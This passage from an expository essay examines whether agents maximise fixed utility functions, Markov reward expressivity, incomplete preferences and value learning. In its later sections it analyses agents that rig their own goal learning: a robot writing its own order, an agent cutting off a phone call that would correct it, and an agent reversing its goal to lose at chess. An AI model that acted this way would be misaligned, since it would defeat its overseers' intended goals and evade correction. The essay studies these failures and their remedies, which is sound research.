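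Charging for departures solves both problems. Let each departure cost 1 and let conforming actions earn nothing. Leaving the valley then costs 0 and staying costs 1, however many days remain. After a slip, returning to the policy costs nothing more, while another departure would. (If histories can go on for ever, the charges have to shrink, for example to 1/2, 1/4 and so on for successive days, so that the total stays finite.)

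### What the proof establishes

If an agent's starting state and history determine its actions, its policy maximises a single utility function on histories in every environment. The function stays the same even as the agent learns and changes its goals or its goal-selection rule. If the agent chooses at random, either other policies also maximise the function or the function depends on the random draws.

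The result holds for incompetent agents too. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe a chess program that searches to the end of the game for the best move and ignores its clock. It would lose on time, but the U constructed for it would assign that loss a utility of 1, because the program followed its policy. We have to know the policy before we can write U down, so we can't predict anything from the construction alone.

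Like a representation theorem, the proof implies nothing about what is inside the agent. For Russell and Subramanian, a utility function defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. The proof also does not show that the agent's chosen goals are sub-goals. Looking for apples would be a sub-goal only if the forager did it *in order to* act as its policy prescribes, and nothing suggests that it does.

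### Shah's argument about goal-directed behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, uses the construction against a coherence argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from the claim that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility can be led into a sure loss. A highly intelligent agent would avoid such losses, so it would maximise expected utility. Many people then infer that it would pursue goals in the world, perhaps dangerously.

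Shah objects to the last step. Since every policy maximises some utility function, maximising one can't be what makes an agent goal-directed. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches, yet it has no goal in the ordinary sense, and nobody can exploit it by offering it trades. Shah accepts that advanced AI may be goal-directed. He thinks an agent with an explicit utility function inside it probably would be, and that people may well want to build goal-directed agents. But these are further premises that don't follow from coherence.

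His argument depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose someone with circular preferences between tea, coffee and juice pays a penny for each swap. After three swaps, she has the drink she started with and is three pennies poorer. She violates transitivity if the outcomes are drinks, but if they are histories, she may just rank the one with three swaps and three pennies paid highest. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that when outcomes are histories, the lotteries for two different actions have no outcomes in common, because no history contains both actions at the same point. The agent therefore never faces many of the comparisons that the axioms are about.

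Defenders of the coherence argument reply that they meant utility over ordinary outcomes, and that real agents come from processes that penalise cyclical behaviour. Levine makes a similar point: an agent that pays for each trade around a cycle ends up poorer, so competition may favour agents that can be modelled well as maximising an objective. Shah can accept this reply because it adds a premise about how agents come to exist. The reply also restricts what utility can depend on, whereas the proof allows utility to depend on anything in the history.

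In a later discussion, another researcher objected that the argument from histories works less well when we specify everything a system would do in counterfactual situations. Shah agreed that expected utility maximisation is not vacuous in that case, but maintained that coherence alone doesn't show that AI is dangerous. His concession seems to contradict the proof, since a policy already specifies what the agent would do after every history, and we can still construct a utility function for it.

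The two are compatible if the concession concerns ordinary outcomes. Suppose apples yield 1 if there is fruit and 0 if there isn't, while berries always yield 0.5. We tell a forager the chance of fruit, and it picks apples when the chance is 1, berries when it is 0.6 and apples when it is 0.4. Let v be its utility for a day's yield, and suppose the first choice is not a tie, so v(1) > v(0.5). The second choice requires 0.6v(1) + 0.4v(0) ≤ v(0.5), so v(0) must be below v(1). The third requires 0.4v(1) + 0.6v(0) ≥ v(0.5). Together, the last two imply that a 0.4 chance of fruit is at least as good as a 0.6 chance, so v(0) can't be below v(1). Each choice fits some utility function for daily yield, but no single function fits all three. A function on histories can fit them all if the history includes what we told the forager. For example, it can assign 1 to "told 0.6, berries" and to "told 0.4,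 apples".

The concession also makes sense if "counterfactual behaviour" includes hypothetical choices between any two lotteries over histories, even lotteries that no action would offer. The agent's preferences between those lotteries could be circular, in which case no utility function would represent them. The agent's policy would still maximise U, because a policy covers only the choices that the agent could face.

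## What if utility may depend only on outcomes or summed rewards?

If utility may depend only on how a history ends, or only on a sum of rewards earned along the way, the behavioural reading can be false. Suppose a musician with a guitar and $100 would rather have a violin, so she pays a dealer $5 to swap. After a few months of going to guitar concerts, she comes to prefer the guitar and pays another $5 to swap back. She knew both instruments well from the start, so only her tastes have changed. At each trade, she expected to keep the instrument she was getting.

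Let u(instrument, money) be a utility function on what she ends up with. The first trade requires u(violin, 95) ≥ u(guitar, 100), and the second requires u(guitar, 90) ≥ u(violin, 95). Together they imply u(guitar, 90) ≥ u(guitar, 100). If she always prefers more money to less, no such function exists.

A utility function on histories can still fit both trades, because one exists for her whole policy. For example, it can rank the violin above the guitar in histories without concerts and below it in histories with them. But the restricted claim that she maximised a fixed utility function over her instrument and her money is false. It might have been true if she had kept the violin, so learning whether it is true gives us information about her.

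### Four axioms and a sum

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually restrict utility to a sum of rewards. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal, the reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. It treats a goal as a preference relation on lotteries over finite histories and starts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms.

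Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them, and transitivity rules out preference cycles. Continuity rules out abrupt preference reversals, and independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

Ordinary goals can violate these axioms, as Bowling and colleagues show for goals with a constraint on an average. Suppose a courier wants to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping the expected number of accidents to at most 0.1 a month. Schedule A gives 100 deliveries and 0.1 accidents, and schedule B gives 200 deliveries and 0.2 accidents. The courier prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now mix each schedule equally with staying at home, which gives no deliveries and no accidents. The mixture with A gives 50 deliveries and 0.05 accidents, and the one with B gives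 100 deliveries and 0.1 accidents. Both respect the limit, so the courier prefers the mixture with B and violates independence.

If preferences satisfy all four axioms, some utility function u on histories represents them, and we can always write it as a sum. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step t after history h as

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

If the empty history has utility 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. So requiring utility to be a sum of rewards rules out no utility function, as long as each step's reward may depend on everything before it. For example, the musician's reward for getting the guitar back could depend on whether she had been to the concerts.

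### What a Markov reward requires

A Markov reward depends only on the current step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal has one if and only if the preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, Temporal γ-Indifference. Let t be a single step, consisting of one observation and one action, and let t·A be the lottery A with t placed in front of every history in it. The axiom requires that each step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

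1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A,

where ∼ means that the agent is indifferent. In terms of utility, this amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

Placing the same step before two prospects may shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse which one is preferred. If γ(t) is 1, the axiom applies to a fair coin flip. Suppose the flip decides whether someone hears a concert or a lecture, and one of the two comes after an hour in a waiting room. The axiom requires her to be indifferent to which one follows the wait, because her chances of the concert, the lecture and the wait are the same either way.

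The reward follows from the equation. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, we get

u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) · u(A).

So u(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is the discount on everything after it. Applying this to each step in turn gives the utility of any history as a discounted sum of Markov rewards.

The musician's two trades don't fit the utility equation. Let A be a life with the guitar, B a life with the violin, and t the concerts, treated as one step. A utility function on histories that explains both trades must rank B above A, but t·A above t·B. The left side of the equation is then positive, while the right side is negative or zero, whatever the value of γ(t).

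The result also depends on how preferences between histories carry over to policies. Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if the histories it leads to are at least as good at every length beyond some point. *The syntax and semantics of goals* points out that under this assumption the preference can switch back and forth for a long time, provided it eventually settles, and calls for research into alternative assumptions.

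### When a step changes the stakes

One might think that if the past never affects how an agent compares its options for the future, its utility must be a plain sum of rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show that this is wrong. Their axiom of memorylessness requires that, for any past τ that ends in a given state and any lotteries L and M that start there,

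τ·L ≽ τ·M if and only if L ≽ M,

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". Together with the four axioms, it gives a utility function of the form

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) · u(τ),

where τ is now whatever follows the step t, and m(t) is a positive number. Each step has a reward and also a multiplier on all later utility.

A utility function is unique only up to its zero point and unit. By memorylessness, the agent ranks the options for L the same way whether or not t comes first, so u(t·L) and u(L) represent the same preferences over L and can differ only in zero point and unit. The reward is the difference in zero point, and the multiplier is the difference in unit.

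For example, suppose a rich starter is worth 2 to a diner but halves her enjoyment of whatever follows, while a plain starter is worth 1 and has no effect on what follows. A fine main course is worth 4 and a simple one 3.5. She prefers the fine main course after either starter, so her preferences are memoryless. But the rich starter and the fine main course together are worth 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, which is less than the 1 + 3.5 = 4.5 she gets from the plain starter and the simple main course.

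To remove the multiplier, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, which they call additivity. For any pasts τ₁ and τ₂ that end in the same state, lotteries L and M that start there, other lotteries N and K, and any probability p,

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

if and only if

p(τ₂·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₂·M) + (1 − p)K.

L and M have the same past on each line. Replacing that past with another must not affect the comparison, even though N and K may differ. The better starter and the better main course must therefore always make the better meal. The diner's preferences violate this, so no plain sum of rewards for the courses represents them.

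Bowling and colleagues prove that their own axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any number greater than or equal to 0, and to additivity if γ(t) is always 1. A multiplier can therefore represent some effects of learning. If the concerts had made all music matter twice as much to the musician, a multiplier of 2 would represent the change. But no multiplier can represent her coming to prefer the guitar, because multipliers are never negative.

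Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider goals for which only the final state matters, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in gymnastics. The utility of a history is then φ(end) − φ(start), for some function φ on states. The musician's trades at the beginning violated this restriction, if we take the state to be her instrument and money.

### A task without a Markov reward

A Markov reward can fit any behaviour in which the agent's action depends only on the current state. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note, we can give a reward of 1 for the action that the agent's policy prescribes and −1 for any other. So to show that no Markov reward fits an agent's behaviour, we need a case in which it takes different actions in the same state.

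A goal may allow several policies and rule out others. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each kind, they prove that there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples is the task "always move the same direction" on a grid. A smaller version shows why it fails. A robot passes two junctions, whichever way it turns, and must turn the same way at both. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for left and right at the first junction, and l₂ and r₂ those at the second. Then

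V(left, left) + V(right, right) = l₁ + l₂ + r₁ + r₂ = V(left, right) + V(right, left).

If the two acceptable policies were both better than the two unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The rewards therefore can't favour exactly the acceptable policies. Discounting doesn't change this, because it affects the rewards at each junction equally under all four policies.

A robot that always turns left still maximises a Markov reward for turning left. But under that reward, turning right twice is a failure, although the task allows it. The reward therefore fits the robot's behaviour but does not represent the goal.

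Such tasks are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and checked whether a Markov reward existed for each set. Most of their environments had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. So even if we can find a reward for an agent's goal in each environment we study, there may be no fixed reward that covers them all.

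### Adding learned scores to the state

Suppose the musician chooses by learned scores. The violin's score starts at $20 and the guitar's at $10, and the concerts raise the guitar's score to $30. She swaps if the gain in score is greater than the $5 price. With the violin and $95, she keeps the violin for months and then swaps it, so she acts differently in the same external state. With no deadline, a Markov reward on instruments and money can at best make keeping and swapping equally good in that state, which doesn't explain why she waited.

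The usual remedy is to add information about the past to the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet had any. This reward depends on the past if the state records only current requests and deliveries, but it becomes Markov if the state also records unfilled requests. Similarly, we can reward the robot at the junctions for repeating its first turn if the state records that turn.

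The same remedy works for some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 next. If it dislikes variation in its total strongly enough, it chooses the opposite of what it first received, so its total is always 1. Its choice depends on the first reward, so the state has to include that reward.

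For the musician, we add the two scores to the state description. "Violin, $95, violin 20, guitar 10" and "violin, $95, violin 20, guitar 30" are then different states, and she keeps the violin in the first and swaps it for the guitar in the second. A natural reward for a trade is the score of what she gets, minus the score of what she gives up, minus the price. Her first trade, guitar for violin, earns 20 − 10 − 5 = 5, and her second, violin for guitar, earns 30 − 20 − 5 = 5.

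But this reward now depends on the musician's own state as well as on guitars, violins and money, since the guitar earns more only because she has come to score it more highly. If she were maximising the sum of these rewards over her life, she would have a reason to make her tastes change back and forth, because each change makes another trade profitable. Nothing suggests that she wants this. She compares the instruments by the scores she has at the time, and although the sum describes her trades, she isn't trying to maximise it.

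The effect of the restriction also depends on how much we may add to the state. If we add the whole history, a Markov reward can represent anything that a function on histories can, and the restriction has no effect. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) estimates that the number of states can then grow like (|S| + |A|)^H, where |S| is the number of original states, |A| the number of actions and H the length of the history. With four states, three actions and 20 steps, this is about 80 million billion.

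Often much less than a full history is enough. The paper considers an agent with several objectives, each with its own discount rate. As time passes, the less patient objectives lose weight relative to the others, so the agent may rank the same options differently later. One extra number per objective is enough to track this. The musician's two scores are a similarly small addition, and unlike a list of everything that has happened to her, we can also use them to work out what she would do if the dealer charged $15.

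### Goals without a common measure

So far, the musician could always compare her options. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the reward hypothesis excludes goals that an agent cannot compare, because completeness requires the agent to rank every pair. They say happiness and justice may be incomparable, and doubt that a walk on the beach and a breakfast can be measured on a common scale. They don't reject rewards, but want researchers to notice what they give up by using them.

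Incomparability is easy to confuse with indifference. Suppose the student from the earlier sections can't choose between a job in law and one in teaching. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in either job would lead her to choose it. If neither raise would, she has no complete ranking of the jobs. An observer who makes her choose may miss this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this problem with the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values, since the people who supply it generally have to pick one of the alternatives.

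We can represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, and count an option as better only if every function ranks it higher. For example, one function might assign 10 to law and 6 to teaching, while another assigns 6 to law and 10 to teaching. If a raise adds 1 to law under both functions, law has 11 and 7, so the first function still ranks law higher and the second still ranks teaching higher.

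Suppose a civil service job scores 7 on both functions, so under this representation the student prefers neither law nor teaching to it. A fair coin toss between law and teaching has an expected score of 8 on both functions. She therefore prefers the toss to the civil service job, which is odd because she prefers neither of the toss's possible results to that job. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, they can't satisfy independence and also avoid this kind of result.

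Several rewards together can also express more than a single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of Markov rewards that characterises it. For the robot at the junctions, two rewards are enough. One gives 1 for turning left at the first junction and −1 for turning left at the second, and the other gives the opposite. If we require a total of at least 0 on both rewards, only the two acceptable policies pass.

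But having several goals does not by itself rule out a single reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) grants that a fixed function can combine an animal's drives into one number, and that the state can include weights that vary with context. The obstacle, it argues, is that the drives act as minimum requirements and so violate independence, much as the courier's limit on accidents does. Strict priorities violate continuity instead. If someone cares about speed only when safety is equal, no gain in speed makes up for even a tiny loss of safety. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for priorities of this kind.

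In *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, Edmonds connects incomparability with learned goals. He imagines an agent that wants both income and love but has no meaningful way to convert one into the other. The agent will still choose, but Edmonds argues that inferring an exchange rate from its choice is circular, because the utility function was supposed to explain that choice. The function would be useful only if the same rate predicted the agent's choices in other situations.

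Edmonds thinks it often would not. Chess players can't calculate which early moves will win, so they judge positions by the number of pieces, control of the centre and time left on the clock. The trade-off between these indicators varies with the position and the opponent, and perhaps even between two games with the same position and opponent. He concludes that the trade-off results from the decision rather than motivating it. An agent with several indicators and no common measure has to learn its goals by building a model of what the indicators require. He distinguishes this from breaking a main goal into sub-goals.

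The chess example is weaker than Edmonds suggests, because the players have a common measure, the chance of winning, even though they can't calculate it. A defender of the fixed-goal claim can say that the players want to win throughout and that the indicators are rough evidence of how to do it. Contrary to Edmonds, a single utility function also needn't change when a soldier finds that he can't reach a certain place and pursues other aims. The function may value reaching it as much as before, even though no action now leads there. The agent that wants income and love is a better example, because there is no further result by which to judge its trade-offs. If it learns to put love first in one situation and income first in another, we have no reason to think that it is estimating a fixed rate of exchange.

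### Does the threat of losses force a single utility function?

A defender may reply that an agent without a single utility function will lose things it values, and so won't last. For incomplete preferences, the usual argument is a money pump. The student has a law firm's offer that includes a raise. She doesn't prefer it to teaching, so she may trade it for the teaching job. She doesn't prefer teaching to the law job without the raise, so she may then trade the teaching job for that one. She ends up with a job she considers worse than her first offer.

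The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that this forces her to have complete preferences. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, she can avoid the loss by refusing any option she likes less than one she has already turned down. After giving up the law job with the raise, she refuses the law job without it and keeps the teaching job. This never goes against her preferences if they are transitive and she knows which offers are coming, because she can plan ahead and give up an offer only if doing so leads to something she doesn't like less. The paper adds that Petersen has turned this reply into a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

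Thornley also argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else suffer avoidable losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness and does not mention losses. One can prove that an agent that puts a price on every swap must avoid certain cycles or lose money, but such an agent already has complete preferences. Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments in a 2022 book, objects that the student has no reason to refuse the lower-paid law job once the better offer is gone. Thornley answers that he is predicting what advanced artificial agents may do, and they could well follow the rule whether or not rationality requires it.

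Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker claim about losses. She accepts Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but argues that losses put pressure on an agent to change its actual preferences, however its behaviour looks from outside. In her example, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes $1 off for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less access than it had for $5. Although some utility function ranks this sequence highest, the program has a reason to change if it actually prefers better memberships and more money but weighs them inconsistently.

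Grace describes three ways such pressure could work: agents may correct themselves, their makers may correct them, or more coherent agents may outcompete them. She doesn't claim that the pressure is strong, and notes that humans are still incoherent. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent can correct itself only if it can detect the problem, faces a large enough risk of loss, wants to become coherent because of that risk, and can alter its preferences.

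Even a strong pressure might not affect the musician. Grace says a creature that values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days faces no obvious internal pressure, because its preferences don't conflict. The musician's preferences don't conflict at any one time either, and each trade left her better off by the standard she had at the time.

Grace and Thornley disagree more directly about another of her examples. A creature is indifferent to trading blue balls for a red ball at any rate between ten and fifteen blue balls. It could trade fifteen blue balls for a red one, then trade the red one back for ten, losing five blue balls. Grace expects it to settle on a single exchange rate, such as twelve. Under Thornley's rule, it can avoid the loss without settling on a rate, because it refuses to trade the red ball for ten blue balls after giving up fifteen for it.

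One objection to the rule is that an agent that follows it gradually comes to behave as if its preferences were complete. Thornley accepts this, but only once the agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which may take very long or never happen. The price at which the creature seems to value red balls would then depend on which offers it received first. If it started by buying a ball for fifteen, it won't sell for less, whereas if it started by selling one for ten, it won't pay more than ten to buy it back. Its later choices may fit a single utility function over balls, but that function would result from its earlier choices and so could not have guided them.

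## When does learning a goal amount to finding out about a fixed one?

Learning a goal amounts to finding out about a fixed one only if the right answer doesn't depend on how the agent learns it. The musician had no right answer to find, since her tastes simply changed. The fixed-goal claim is more plausible for an agent that is unsure which goal is right and looks for evidence. Suppose a workshop robot doesn't know whether its owner wants spoons or a chair. If it asks and then makes a chair, we can reasonably say that its goal all along was to make what the owner wanted, which turned out to be a chair.

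### The value learner

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) defines a value learner as an agent that has a set of candidate utility functions, assigns each a probability of being the right one, and updates these probabilities using its history. Dewey claims that a value learner can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, as long as its designers give it "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about that function.

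Let P(U | h) be the probability that the agent gives to candidate U after the complete history h. To evaluate an action, it considers each history that could follow, scores that history by every candidate, and weights each score by the probability it would then give the candidate. The value of action a is

Σ P(h | a) · [Σ P(U | h) · U(h)],

where the outer sum runs over histories and the inner one over candidates. The inner sum depends only on h, so we can treat it as a utility function in its own right, the agent's effective utility:

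U\*(h) = Σ P(U | h) · U(h), summed over the candidates U.

The candidates and the rule that assigns them probabilities after each history never change, so U\* is one fixed function of histories. The value learner maximises the expected value of U\* throughout, however often its working goal changes.

Suppose the robot has time to make ten spoons or one chair. One candidate counts spoons and the other counts chairs, and at first each has probability 0.5. A clerk knows what the owner wants and will write it in the order book if the robot asks. The robot treats the entry as conclusive.

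| History | P(spoons) | P(chair) | U\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk writes "spoons", robot makes ten spoons | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Clerk writes "chair", robot makes a chair | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clerk writes "chair", robot makes ten spoons | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody writes anything, robot makes ten spoons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, and the best the robot can do without asking is 5, so it asks.

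This function is more informative than the one constructed from an agent's policy, because we can write it down before we know the policy. We can predict from the candidates and the rule for evidence that the robot will ask, and that it would stop asking if the penalty for a question exceeded 0.5. If the robot also contains these parts and calculates with them, there is some support for the mechanistic reading too.

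But "its real goal" could now mean either U\* or the right candidate. The robot has had U\* from the start and learns nothing about it, so if we say that the robot was learning its real goal, we must mean the right candidate. The existence of U\* doesn't imply that there is a right candidate.

### Acting on the current estimate

An agent can have the same candidates and probabilities and still fail to maximise U\*. Suppose a second robot uses its current probabilities to score everything it might do later. Ten spoons are then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and a chair is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it asks the clerk, it will make spoons half the time and a chair half the time, which it values at 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75. This is less than 5, so it makes spoons without asking.

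*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this mistake with an agent that can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and that assigns each a 50% chance of being the right thing to do. By the agent's current values, asking which is right is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5. If it scored each future act by the values it would have at the time, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. The essay *value learners and wireheading* makes the same point about a drone that has to deliver a sandwich, arguing that the drone must judge its actions by the utility function it will have after acting.

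If the evidence is honest, current probabilities give the correct value for a plan that ignores whatever the agent learns later, such as always making spoons, but too low a value for plans that respond to new evidence. The second robot therefore fails to maximise U\* when further evidence could change what it should make and its present choice affects whether it gets that evidence or can still use it. If no more evidence is available, both robots make the same choice. If the clerk always telephones at ten, the second robot has a reason to unplug the telephone, because it currently estimates that the call would reduce the value of its day from 5 to 2.75.

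### Writing in the order book

Now suppose the robot can write in the order book itself, and its rule treats any entry as conclusive, whoever wrote it. If it writes "spoons" and makes ten spoons, the spoon candidate has probability 1 and U\* is 10. Asking the clerk is worth only 5.5, so a value learner will write its own order.

The same effective utility scores both options, but the robot finds out what the owner wants only if it asks. If it writes "spoons" instead, half the time she wants a chair and gets ten useless spoons. Judged by what she wants, writing "spoons" yields 5 on average, less than the 5.5 from asking.

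The fault is in the rule for evidence, which gives weight to the robot's own entries even though only the clerk's entries depend on the owner's wishes. If the rule gave the robot's entries no weight, the probabilities would stay at 0.5 after it wrote "spoons", this course would be worth 5, and the robot would ask instead. *value learners and wireheading* argues that value learners can't cheat in the traditional way, by tampering with their own utility function, because updating is part of an abstract calculation rather than a physical event. This is true of the robot, but it can cheat without tampering with anything, by choosing a history to which its rule already gives a high score.

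The robot's incentive to cheat also depends on how we scale the candidate utility functions. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so we could count a chair as 10 instead of 1. Asking and writing would then both be worth 10, and the robot would gain nothing by cheating, although it could still write anything in the book.

### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes the difference between the two courses precise. It studies agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. These reward functions score complete histories, so they are utility functions in the sense used here.

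Let μ be an environment, which gives the probability of each observation after every history and action. The agent has a prior over environments and updates it by Bayes' rule. Its learning process is *uninfluenceable* if there are probabilities η(U | μ), which depend only on the environment, such that for every candidate U and complete history h

P(U | h) = Σ η(U | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over the environments μ.

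The environment determines which candidate goal is right, or how likely each is to be right, and the agent's history is only evidence about which environment it is in.

The second property is weaker. Let e(h) = Σ P(U | h) · U be the mixture of candidates that the agent has at the end of history h. The process is *unriggable* if, at every point, the expected final mixture is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. With two candidates, the agent can't change the expected final probability of either one. The robot's process is riggable, because writing "spoons" raises the expected probability of the spoon candidate from 0.5 to 1.

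Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Whatever a Bayesian agent plans to do, its current probability for each environment equals the average of the probabilities it may have later, and η converts these into probabilities for the candidates. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues show this with the example of a child choosing between banking and medicine who asks one parent and treats the answer as final.

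If the child knows that the parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

In the intermediate case, all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Either parent then gives each answer half the time, so the process is unriggable. But suppose that the mother would in fact say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, while a child who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is. No η can match both results, because it would have to make banking the right career and medicine the right career in the same environment.

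Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, usually over a larger set of environments, that predicts the same observations and gives the same mixture after every complete history. It therefore has the same effective utility and the same optimal behaviour. In the new process for the child in the intermediate case, the right utility function is 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function if both parents would say "banker", and half of each function if they would disagree. After the mother says "banker", these two environments are equally likely, so their utility functions average to the banker function.

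The arithmetic works, but the child had no such combination in mind. Armstrong and colleagues chose these functions to fit the learning process, much as we can choose a utility function to fit any policy. An optimal child behaves the same under both processes, so its behaviour can't show which description is correct.

Effective utility can't show this either. Armstrong and colleagues note that we can't deduce from it whether a learning process is riggable. For example, an agent could have the robot's U\* as its only candidate and be certain of it. Its learning process would be uninfluenceable, since it would give the same answer in every environment, but its effective utility would be the same as that of the robot that can write its own orders.

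### Choices that are worse by every candidate

Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose an action that scores worse than an alternative under every candidate function. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the child whose mother will say "banker" and whose father will say "doctor", the banker function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1 whichever parent the child asks, but asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under both. The child expects 10 − 1 = 9 from asking the mother and 1 from asking the father, so it asks the mother. Asking the father would have scored higher under both functions, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function. The child chooses wrongly because it compares the banker function's score for asking the mother with the doctor function's score for asking the father.

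Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if, by every candidate, its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this if it maximises effective utility. A riggable process doesn't always lead to such a sacrifice, but we can always replace its candidates with others so that it does. (The replacement must preserve mixtures, so that a half-and-half mixture of two candidates becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements.)

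Unriggable learning can still go wrong if the agent can influence it. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can reverse this goal. White's victory is the goal with probability 0.5 either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the goal and plays to lose.

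Armstrong found a similar gap in 2015. He first proposed that an agent's actions should not change the expected probability that any candidate goal is right. Suppose an agent can make three of one thing but only one of another, and doesn't yet know which is which. It expects an informant to say that making the harder one is the right goal. The candidates are still equally likely on average, so his condition holds. But the agent expects a utility of 1 if it asks and 1.5 if it doesn't, so it avoids asking. He concludes that the expected probabilities must also stay the same given any particular fact, such as which thing is harder to make.

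One remedy is to define the right goal by something that the agent can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise a reward function that someone wrote on a sheet in an envelope. If the function was written an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it is, but if it will be written in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the goal is instead what someone *would* have written in an hour had the agent never been switched on, the agent can't influence it, whatever it puts in the envelope. In general, we can choose a default policy and define the right goal as the one that the original process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy.

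They tested this on a small grid with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. The father stands closer to the starting square than the mother. The default policy is to ask the mother, so her answer defines the right goal. The standard agent is undecided until it gets an answer, and it treats the first answer as final. The corrected agent defines its goal using the default policy.

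| The parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Score by its own U\* | Score by the mother's answer | Corrected agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

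In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but taking the money counts in full only after the agent has heard her say it. In the second row, the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", and it avoids asking because it would then have to settle for the stethoscope.

This second result seems to conflict with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information can't lower an agent's expected utility. London and Mohseni (2025) point out in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that such guarantees can fail when the agent's actions change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. By the standard agent's rule, the right goal is "doctor" if the agent asks and half of each if it doesn't, so asking changes the goal as well as informing the agent about it.

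### Recent work on learned rewards

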